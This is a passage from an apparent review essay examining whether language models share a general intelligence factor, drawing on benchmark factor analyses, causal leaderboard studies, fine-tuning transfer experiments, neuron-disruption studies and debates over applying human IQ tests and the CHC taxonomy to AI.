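The structured model did better than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test did not account for both methods being evaluated on the same subtasks. A paired test on the published errors gives p ≈ 0.18, which is still not significant. One subtask, on sequences of events in time, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error.

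Both methods were much more accurate than size alone, and the difference between them was smaller. A model's other scores contain a lot of information about the held-out score that its size does not, so forecasts from the components reflect more than size. These forecasts were fairly easy, though, because every held-out subtask came from the same benchmark and had the same multiple-choice format as the others.

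### Do intelligence tests predict useful work?

Users care more about practical tasks than about other benchmarks. Many people treat the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of general intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and on tests of question answering, programming and extracting names from text. They report that ARC-AGI scores have only a limited correlation with both.

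The evidence for this is thin, since the main text presents it in two charts and gives no correlation coefficients. A weak correlation between two tests is compatible with a general factor. If ARC-AGI and LMArena each had a loading of 0.6, a one-factor model would predict a correlation of only 0.36 between them. The finding is a better argument against relying on any single intelligence test than against the factor.

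Dhar and colleagues also draw a conceptual distinction between the aim of building systems that do many things well and the belief that one real property, intelligence, makes this possible. A system could do many things well without any such property if the tasks had overlapping requirements, much as in Thomson's theory. The paper therefore advises evaluators to measure how broadly and reliably a model performs, without referring to intelligence. This advice is sensible because an average over many varied tasks is useful whatever explains it.

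A thought experiment by Dhar and colleagues is a weak argument against a real capacity. In it, an engineer designs a robot for handball, badminton and polo around a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands, but Dhar and colleagues only assume that the demands are incompatible. Their formal definition of realism gives each AI model a set of hidden numbers, and a separate function for each task turns those numbers into a score. Any finite set of models fits this definition with one hidden number per model, because an analyst could give each model a serial number and let each function look up that model's score. A good fit of this kind is therefore no evidence for or against a capacity.

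### Rating the questions

A factor score depends on which other models are in the matrix. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2026, avoid this by rating the questions. Their method, ADeLe, has three steps:

1. A language model reads each question and uses written rubrics to rate it on 18 demands, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. The demands include logical reasoning, social understanding and five fields of knowledge. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.
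2. The AI model under study answers 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. For each demand, the researchers plot the model's success rate against the level of the demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. At each level they count only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a hard logic question does not lower the model's ability in, say, social understanding.

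The result is a profile of 18 abilities. If a question needs level 4 logical reasoning and level 2 knowledge, a model with level 3 reasoning and level 5 knowledge will probably fail, and the profile shows that insufficient reasoning ability is the likely cause.

A model's profile is calculated without using other models' scores, so adding models to the matrix or removing them doesn't change it. In the supplement to the published version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters more for AI than for people, because models change so fast that researchers would have to recheck results based on a particular population every year. They concede that the profiles still depend somewhat on the battery, in which some demands tend to occur together. The profiles also depend on which rubrics the researchers wrote, since the method cannot detect an ability that has no rubric.

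Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on the ratings alone. They compared the forests with two methods that use the wording of the question. The table uses the same measure of prediction that Hardy and colleagues used to compare six structures. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

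| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings keep more of their accuracy on unfamiliar material, which suggests they describe something general about the questions. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to gaps in the training data, including too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

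Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step gained most in quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and social understanding. Different causes therefore seem to raise different abilities. This doesn't rule out a strong general factor across the 15 models, which answered between 10% and 84% of questions correctly.

ADeLe predicts which questions a given model will fail, which a factor score alone can't show. Its forecasts are therefore closer to evidence of a cause inside each model than a correlation across models is. But they don't identify a mechanism, because most systems fail more often on harder questions, and a model with 18 unrelated skills would also have an ability profile.

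### Barometers and storms

A falling barometer predicts a storm because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure, so holding up the needle wouldn't prevent the storm. The prediction fails when the needle falls for a reason unrelated to the weather, such as someone carrying the barometer up a mountain.

Forecasts from the general factor could fail in the same way. Suppose coding and mathematics scores correlate at 0.74 only because developers' budgets differ, as they could in Burnham's contingent world. If the two sets of scores have the same spread, a model 20 points above average in coding should be about 15 points above average in mathematics. That forecast will be right on average as long as developers divide their budgets in the usual way. But if one developer spends only on coding and gains 20 points there, the mathematics forecast will rise by about 15 points while the actual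 mathematics score does not change.

The forecasts that Ruan and colleagues fixed in advance were not tested on a change of this kind, because their test set closed on 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The relations between benchmarks may also drift, as the forecasts in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* suggested.

If a factor predicts scores on benchmarks that were not used to estimate it, the correlations extend beyond the original battery, and leaked questions or training for a few particular tests are unlikely to be the main reason for them. If it also predicts scores for models released later, chance is an implausible explanation. The correlations then probably have some systematic source, which could be an upstream cause, an internal capacity or many components that tasks share.

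The barometer comparison is also compatible with realism. A barometer measures air pressure, which helps to drive the weather even though the needle doesn't cause storms. A factor score could likewise measure a capacity that models use on many tasks. Forecasts would support this view more strongly if they stayed accurate after developers changed their methods. Such a change should weaken correlations that come from spending habits, but scores on tasks that rely on the same capacity should stay correlated.

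Even a forecast that held up under such changes could reflect a stable upstream cause. Kearns declines to draw causal conclusions from the leaderboard data for a similar reason, and suggests that future studies intervene on model circuits that seem linked to a capability.

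## Has a general capacity been found at work inside a model?

Researchers have found that training a model on mathematics can improve its performance on other tasks, and that related tasks share groups of neurons. None of the experiments described below traced the general factor to a component inside a model.

### Differences between models and processes within one

Suppose a factor model gives everyone at John's level of intelligence a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. Borsboom and colleagues point out that this could mean two things. John might succeed on 70% of his attempts. Or 70% of the people at his level might always succeed and the other 30% always fail, in which case 70% is not any individual's chance of success. If each person answers only once, the scores look the same either way.

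Local homogeneity is the assumption that one statistical model describes both a group and each of its members. It does not follow from the factor model. Borsboom and colleagues consider it untestable in people, because a fair repetition would require erasing all memory of the first attempt. A language model can start each attempt with the same parameters and no memory of the last one, so the assumption can be tested in AI. But if a hundred language models with the same factor score each succeeded in 70% of their attempts, that would show only that the factor describes each model's results, and would leave open what produces them.

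An extreme case makes the gap clear. Suppose four models each consist of four separate modules, one per benchmark, with no parts in common. Their developers divide training compute equally among the modules, and every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to each module's score:

| Training compute | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
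| 10 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Every correlation across the four models is exactly 1, so a single factor explains all the variance and every benchmark has a loading of 1. Yet deleting a model's mathematics module would leave its other three scores unchanged. Someone could then make sixteen copies of the third model, one for each combination of upgraded and untouched modules, where an upgrade adds 10 points. Every correlation across these copies would be zero, so they would have no general factor.

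### What should happen when someone changes the capacity

If the general factor is an internal capacity, changing it in one AI model while leaving task-specific skills alone should most affect the benchmarks with the highest loadings. Borsboom and colleagues note that, under the factor model, raising the factor by some amount raises the expected score on each item by that amount times the item's loading.

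For example, suppose two benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.5. Lowering the capacity by half a standard deviation should reduce the model's score by 9 points on the first and 5 on the second. The separate-modules example has no such capacity, so no single change to a module could produce this pattern.

Removing a part that every task needs, such as the input layer, would also lower every score, but the size of each loss would depend on the model's earlier score and not on the test's loading on the general factor. If a model scores 85% on one four-option test and 45% on another, removing its input layer would bring both scores down to about 25%, the level of guessing, so the losses would be 60 and 20 points. Milder damage is more informative, especially when compared with equally large damage to other parts. *Evaluating Contrast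 Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison in 16 models, measuring the effect of removing selected units against the effect of removing random units and the least active ones.

### A causal order inferred from a leaderboard

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried, without altering the models, to find out how capabilities affect one another. They used the newer Hugging Face leaderboard, whose six benchmarks Hardy and colleagues also analysed, and identified the base model behind 3,360 of its 4,576 entries. A good base model raises the scores of all models fine-tuned from it, so they compared each entry only with others that had the same base.

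Models within each of these groups have the same size and original training, yet the first component still explains much of the variance in their scores. Among the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B it explains 75%, close to the 76% for the whole leaderboard. Across the eight most common base models, the figure ranges from 63% to 91%. At first sight, this is good evidence that the general factor reflects more than size and original training.

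However, a few models damaged by fine-tuning could produce the same result. Suppose a hundred copies of one model have uncorrelated scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and fine-tuning lowers ten of them by 30 points on every benchmark. The damage adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 30², or 81, to both the variance and the covariance of the scores, so the correlation between any two benchmarks becomes 81/(81 + 9), or 0.9. The leaderboard does contain models with a lower average than their own base model. When Jin and colleagues removed them, the variance in two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, shrank markedly. Some of the general factor within families may therefore reflect how much fine-tuning damaged each model.

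To infer causes, Jin and colleagues relied on an asymmetry. If general ability affects mathematics, anything that changes general ability will also change mathematics, but something that changes only mathematics will leave general ability alone. Their method looks for this pattern:

1. Within each group, find weighted sums of the six scores that vary independently of one another. These stand for separate influences of fine-tuning, called sources.
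2. Look for three capabilities, calculated from the scores in the same way in every group, that can be put in an order. Each may depend on its own source and on the capabilities before it.
3. Try every way of matching the sources to the capabilities, and keep the one that leaves the sources closest to independent.

The final analysis covered models derived from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, drawn from a set of more than 1,500 models. It placed general problem-solving first in the causal order, followed by instruction following and then mathematics. A one-unit gain in general problem-solving raised instruction following by 1.5 to 2.8 units, depending on the base model, and a one-unit gain in instruction following raised mathematics by 0.27 to 0.59 units.

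Some of the capabilities fit their names better than others. General problem-solving is mostly a mix of BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, and mathematics is almost exactly the score on competition mathematics. But the instruction-following capability has a weight of 0.93 on IFEval, the test of formatting instructions, and 0.77 on competition mathematics. A model that improved only at mathematics would therefore also score higher on "instruction following".

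### What the arrows assume

The procedure can find causes in a table of scores only because it takes a good deal for granted:

- Capabilities must translate into scores in the same way for every base model. Three of the eight common base models failed a preliminary check of this. Jin and colleagues also dropped a fourth, Qwen2-7B, because the causal model fitted better without it, which makes the good fit to the remaining four less impressive.
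- Apart from the base model, nothing may affect two capabilities at once except through the arrows. A careful developer with good data could easily improve several together.
- Causation must run one way. Mutualism, in which abilities support each other, is excluded from the start.
- The capabilities must form an order. The method cannot report that two of them are correlated but that neither affects the other, a limitation that Jin and colleagues acknowledge.
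- The sources must not follow bell curves, and the strengths of the arrows must differ enough between base models. Otherwise many different causal orders would fit the data equally well.

The second assumption looks doubtful in their own results. They measure departures from independence with a coefficient that was at most 0.04, but it averages squared quantities, so it can be small even when two sources are clearly correlated. For Llama-3-8B, where the coefficient was 0.03, the sources of instruction following and mathematics have variances of 0.56 and 0.80 and a covariance of 0.26, which gives a correlation of 0.26/√(0.56 × 0.80), or 0.39.

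The general capability also depends on which models and benchmarks are analysed. When Jin and colleagues removed the badly fine-tuned models, the effect of general problem-solving on instruction following fell from 2.76 to 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and from 1.70 to −0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B. When they added two smaller base models instead, the first capability changed from general problem-solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. On the older leaderboard, which had different benchmarks, truthfulness came first and general reasoning second. Among the mathematics subjects of MMLU, college mathematics came before elementary mathematics, which Jin and colleagues call counterintuitive. These results make it hard to treat the order of the capabilities as a fact about how language models work.

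They did test one arrow by experiment. They fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured the effect on competition mathematics. The arrows imply a specific gain. For Llama-3-8B, mathematics should rise by 0.27 times the rise in instruction following, which is itself 0.93 times the gain on IFEval plus 0.77 times the gain in mathematics. (The other four scores have small weights and barely moved.) With a gain of 38 points on IFEval, instruction following should rise by 0.93 × 38/(1 − 0.77 × 0.27), or about 45, and mathematics by 12 points. The same calculation gives the other predictions:

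| Base model | Gain on IFEval | Predicted gain in mathematics | Actual gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | None (not in the causal analysis) | −1 |

Jin and colleagues take the improvement in the Qwen models as support for the arrow. The gains are in the right direction, but they are less than a third of what the arrows predict, and Llama-3-8B did not improve at all. Training on the test's own prompts may have raised IFEval scores more than it improved instruction following, which could explain the shortfall.

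The arrows that start from general problem-solving matter more for the general factor, but no experiment tested them. Jin and colleagues tried to raise that capability by fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, but even scores on that benchmark hardly changed. They suggest that the capability depends mainly on the compute used to train the base model. That would make it hard to change by fine-tuning, but one would equally expect this dependence on compute if compute improved many separate skills.

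### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, changed a model directly and measured what else improved. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows scores before and after:

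| Benchmark | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
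| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting fabrications) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every other score in the table. This result is the best evidence here for something general inside a model, because the gains appeared in a single network that had no extra training on science, programming or conversation. It is also evidence against the most extreme version of Epoch AI's contingent world, in which no skill helps any other.

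Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to give answers in a usable form. Planning accounts for two thirds of the total gain on the four reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics, and it rose even more after imitation training, which made the model worse at programming and medical questions. A base model hasn't been trained to answer requests, so its planning score of 10.7 may partly reflect answers in an unusable form. If so, almost any training that taught it to finish with a clear answer could have produced a large gain.

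The planning score also distorts the index that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer, which is the average percentage gain on other tasks divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. Another version of the model, trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning, has an index of +741.5 for other reasoning tasks, although it too got worse at programming and medical questions. Without the planning benchmark, its index would be about −25.

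Reinforcement learning and imitation both raised mathematics scores by more than 20 points, but the average of the last four scores in the table rose from 46 to 53 after reinforcement learning and fell to 21 after imitation. If mathematics scores reflected only a general capacity, the two models' other scores should have changed in similar ways. These scores can't show whether imitation improved such a capacity while damaging other skills that conversation requires, or taught only mathematics.

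Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 existing reasoning models and found the same advantage for reinforcement learning, though those models differ in many other ways. In their own experiment, reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity less than imitation did, and it mainly altered the use of logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Plausibly, the model learned to use its existing skills better by working through problems more carefully. It would use such a habit to answer many kinds of question, so the habit would count as an internal capacity. But Huan and colleagues did not locate this habit in the network or check whether it varies between models in line with the general factor. The gains are also not a clean test of the loadings, because mathematics training changes mathematical skill along with anything general.

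Researchers can also follow one model as it changes by testing its checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. Raw correlations between benchmark scores are even less informative across checkpoints than across finished models. If the four rows of the separate-modules table were four checkpoints of a single model, the correlations would still all be 1, because every module improves as training continues. A researcher would need to remove this trend and check whether scores on unrelated benchmarks jump at the same moment, by amounts that match their loadings. Even then, a change in the training data at that moment could also explain the jumps.

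### Switching off neurons

Neuroscientists locate brain regions for language by finding the areas that respond more to language than to a contrasting input. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this approach to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that AlKhamissi's team found neurons with a causal role in language tasks but got mixed results for reasoning.

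Han and colleagues then searched much more broadly, using six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two versions by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. They counted the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model, as important for that task.

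To check their importance, the researchers took the neurons selected for one task and disrupted them while the model worked on another. Disrupting a neuron meant giving it the activity it would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell mostly on tasks from the same domain:

| Source of the disrupted neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
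|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the overall loss of 25.9 points because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and so provides about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. The pattern still held in every domain and in all six models. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, had only a division between language and everything else, so the finer divisions seem to come with the ability to reason.

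These results count against a single mechanism that accounts for most of a model's performance on every task. They fit better with many components that are each reused across tasks but mostly within one domain, as in a version of Thomson's model with a divided pool. They also resemble the separate-modules example, where the scores have a strong general factor even though no component is general.

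But the method would miss an important kind of general component, one that is equally active on both versions of a problem. If a neuron has an activity of 3 on one version and 1 on the other, its score is 2 times its sensitivity, but if its activity is 3 on both, its score is zero, however much the answer depends on it. So the method would never select a component that helped the model keep track of any problem, in the same way for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16. The disruption would not affect that component either, since replacing 3 with 3 changes nothing. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set neurons to zero or to their average activity, but they had still chosen those neurons by the original method.

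Disrupting the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point, although a model has to read a social or physical problem before it can solve it. Most of the language tasks tested small grammatical contrasts, such as "the key is" and "the keys are", so the method found neurons that distinguish singular from plural, not all the neurons a model needs for reading.

The overlap between domains is also consistent with a general capacity. Han and colleagues measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share, divided by the number that either task uses. The average was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. If each task has 2,000 important neurons, a 3.0% overlap means that two tasks from different domains share about 117, compared with about two if each task's neurons were a random 0.1% of the network. The shared neurons might support reasoning of every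 kind, or they might do something routine, such as preparing the next word, since the researchers measured activity only at the last position before the answer. Disrupting just those neurons and testing all 46 tasks would help distinguish these possibilities. The result would still need careful interpretation, because an intervention can also affect correlated information in the network, a limitation that *H-Probes* (2026) notes in its own search for hierarchical structure inside models.

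A component can also seem general because a set of benchmarks tests a narrow range of skills. Arithmetic, logic and code share neurons in all these models, and many of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test mathematics or programming. A component used only for formal reasoning could therefore raise many scores in such a set while contributing little to social or physical reasoning.

### The missing link to the factor

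None of these studies has linked an internal component to the general factor extracted from benchmark scores. Jin and colleagues extracted factors but did not look inside the models. Huan and colleagues changed a model but did not compare the gains with factor loadings. Han and colleagues found components but did not test whether they work better in models with higher factor scores. Their six models would have been too few for that test, since a correlation across six models has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

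To link a component to the general factor, researchers would have to measure that component in dozens of models built on different base models and check whether it is stronger in models with higher factor scores. They would then have to weaken it slightly in several of those models and compare the drop in each benchmark score with that benchmark's loading on the factor, as estimated from other models.

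## Is it intelligence in the human sense?

"General intelligence" has two meanings. Psychologists use it for whatever lies behind the positive correlations between mental tests. In computing, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means high ability, often at a human level, across a wide range of tasks. A strong general factor in benchmark scores is relevant to the psychologists' meaning but is almost no evidence of how capable the models are.

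### A pattern and a level

Weak models can have a strong general factor. If we divide every score in the table of eight invented models by ten, the best model gets 8% on each benchmark, but the correlations are still 0.8, because dividing a column by a constant doesn't change them. Among the 591 real models that Ilić and Gignac analysed, the median model solved fewer than 9% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, yet GSM8K scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.80 with every other test in the battery.

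A group of excellent models can also lack a general factor. If a hundred models all scored about 95% on every benchmark, with small deviations that were unrelated from one benchmark to the next, each model would be an outstanding generalist, but the correlations between benchmarks would be zero.

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, argue that AI researchers should adopt psychologists' definition of intelligence. They define AGI as the variance that AI systems' scores share across diverse tasks, including verbal and spatial ones. They reason that a human level of ability can't be what makes intelligence general, because the general factor appears among people at every level of ability. They also cite studies reporting general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. On their definition, AGI could exist among weak AI systems as well as strong ones.

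The animal studies are a useful precedent. If dogs that do well on one problem tend to do well on others, dogs differ in something general. This doesn't mean that dogs reason as people do, or that anyone could place a dog's factor score on a human scale. The same caution applies to a general factor in language models.

But under this definition, if developers deleted every model except one, there would be no shared variance and therefore no AGI, even though the remaining model could do everything it did before. Someone who wants to know what a particular system can do needs a definition that applies to a single system.

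### Achievement or intelligence?

Gignac and Szodorai offer such a definition for intelligence, as distinct from general intelligence. They define a person's intelligence as their maximal capacity to achieve novel goals through perception and thought, and an AI system's as its maximal capacity to do so through computational algorithms. To measure it, a tester needs a standardized task that is new to the test-taker and has answers that experts can agree on.

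The requirement of novelty separates intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has learned in a particular field through teaching or practice. Gignac and Szodorai also distinguish intelligence from expertise, which is exceptional mastery gained through long practice. They describe two students who could repeat strings of 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, whereas a typical adult can repeat about seven. In another study, people who trained on digits became no better at remembering letters. A span of 82 digits therefore reflects practice and would be a misleading measure of memory in general.

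A language model may be like those students on many tests at once, because developers often train models on material that the tests cover. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that there was more evidence of artificial achievement, and perhaps expertise, than of artificial intelligence.

For this reason, Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open which of the two it measures. Nine of their twelve tests came from MMLU, whose questions cover school and professional subjects. Most of these tests would measure achievement if given to people who had studied those subjects. None of the twelve tested spatial ability, which Ilić and Gignac expect a true AGI factor to include. The correlations don't show which of the two the factor measures either, since better training text could raise a model's achievement in every subject at once.

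Ilić and Gignac also discuss a challenge that the psychologist Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two *Jeopardy!* champions. Detterman proposed that intelligence experts write a new battery of IQ tests for computers. In the easier version, programmers may supply data and algorithms after the fact. In the harder one, the computer must use only the algorithms it already has. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have met the harder version to some extent, since developers know they should not train on benchmarks. That seems generous, because MMLU's questions had been public since 2020 and were not written as an unseen test for these models.

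Newer evidence makes the 2024 conclusion harder to defend for the strongest models. An unsolved mathematical problem is strictly novel, because no training text contains its solution. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress that AI helped to make on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. The models may have learned their methods from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do.

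Transfer between skills also matters, since the people who practised digits gained nothing on letters. Huan and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning improved other skills too. Training it to imitate solutions instead made it worse at programming, which looks more like expertise.

These results are about particular models and don't show that Ilić and Gignac's factor ranks 591 models by their ability to solve new problems. To test that, researchers could calculate factor scores from knowledge exams and see whether those scores predict success on tasks written after all the models had finished training. Haznitrama and colleagues have come closest so far by comparing program-generated puzzles with ordinary benchmarks, but they covered only ten models.

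### When is it the same factor?

People and models both show a positive manifold, but this is not enough to show that they share a factor. As with models of different generations, the comparison requires measurement invariance: the tests must measure the same thing in both groups. In the definition that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take from the statistics literature, two test-takers with the same level of a trait must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. For a single test, the simplest version of the underlying model is

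score = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, λ is the loading, α is the expected score when the trait is at zero, and ε is noise. If each test has the same λ in both groups, a given difference in the trait produces the same difference in scores within either group. Comparing trait levels between the groups requires each test to have the same α in both as well.

Suppose ξ is general ability, with the average person at zero, and the test is recalling a list of digits, with an expected score of α + λξ. Among people, α is 50 points and λ is 10. Among models, λ is also 10 but α is 80, because the digits remain in the model's input while it answers. A model with the same general ability as the average person would score 80, and using the human values of α and λ would place it three units above that person in ability.

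The two general factors could also have different sources. In people, the factor might mostly reflect working memory, while in models it might mostly reflect the amount of training text. Either source would produce positive correlations across all the tests.

Ilić and Gignac did not give their tests to people, so their data can't establish invariance. They do point out some resemblances between the models and people. Knowledge and reading formed a single group factor in the models, and in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren, the corresponding abilities correlated at 0.91. But even identical loadings would not prove that the causes were the same, since Thomson's dice can also produce what looks like a general factor.

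### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and score test questions using the answers of a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, and a score has its usual meaning only for that population. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to interpret a language model's score as a measurement of the same human trait without validating the test again.

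They also criticize the common practice of validating a new "intelligence" benchmark by showing that its scores correlate with those on older ones. If the older benchmarks mainly reflect training compute, the correlation is evidence that the new one does too. A claim about intelligence needs predictions that would probably fail if the claim were false.

Their worked example is a personality test item that asks whether respondents are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness thus explained 36% of the variance in the human answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. For GPT-4, the item's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24, so the item did not measure open-mindedness in particular.

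This example is weaker than the general argument because it compares differences between people with differences between one model's repeated answers. Even in humans, variation between people can have a different structure from variation within one person. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study in which 101 people took nine tests of memory and processing speed on 100 occasions. Each person's abilities tended to rise and fall together, but the correlations were weaker than those between people. Sühr and colleagues report that invariance also failed when they varied the answers in other ways, such as telling the model to answer as different people. But personality tests have no correct answers, so the failure of invariance on one doesn't show that it fails on ability tests too.

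The best reply is that comparing performance requires less than measuring a trait. If a company wants a system to read charts, it helps to know whether the system reads them as accurately as most adults do, whatever happens inside it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing people and AI systems in this way on tests of ten faculties. A system might fall below the human median on some faculties, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative. Their advice also can't apply to research on invariance, since researchers have to give models human tests to find out whether the loadings match.

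The reply justifies saying that a system outperformed most people on certain tasks, but not expecting it to resemble a high-scoring person in other ways. A bar exam score predicts less about an AI system's legal work than about a person's. GPT-4 passed the exam, and people who pass it seldom invent court cases. But in 2025, a US federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that AI had generated.

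### Scoring models on a human taxonomy

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a taxonomy that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points:

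| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The main strength of this approach is that it includes abilities that ordinary benchmarks neglect. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new information from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how strong abilities can hide weak ones. For example, developers compensate for missing long-term memory by letting a model reread very long inputs.

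However, the scores don't show that the taxonomy holds in models. CHC theory groups abilities by how scores vary together among people. If the same groups existed among AI models, tests of one ability would correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. Scores from two models can't show this pattern, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and tied on three, which makes every correlation among the seven exactly 1 and leaves the rest undefined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates CHC theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for machines. The human evidence supports the theory but not those decisions.

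Studies with more models give the taxonomy only partial support. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four CHC abilities to their data and got negative variances. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted 37 benchmarks into their own categories of human ability, then checked whether benchmarks in the same category ranked 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters similarly. They converted the rank correlation *r* between each pair of benchmarks into a distance, √(2(1 − *r*)), which is 0 for identical rankings and about 1.41 for unrelated ones, and grouped the benchmarks that were close together.

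The groups of benchmarks only partly matched human categories. Two mathematics benchmarks correlated at 0.855, and six sets of exam questions formed one group. But SIQA, a test of common sense about social situations, correlated at only 0.20 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests, and three summarization benchmarks fell into three different groups. The groups also changed among models with 10 to 20 billion parameters.

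These mismatches don't prove that abilities are structured differently in models than in people. Zan and colleagues assumed that summarizing and understanding go together in humans but did not test people on the benchmarks. Two of the summarization benchmarks are in Chinese and one is in English, so a model's skill in each language could affect its rankings. Testing only small models also lowers correlations by restricting the range of ability. The taxonomy is a reasonable checklist of things to test, but nobody has shown that it describes how abilities are organized in language models.

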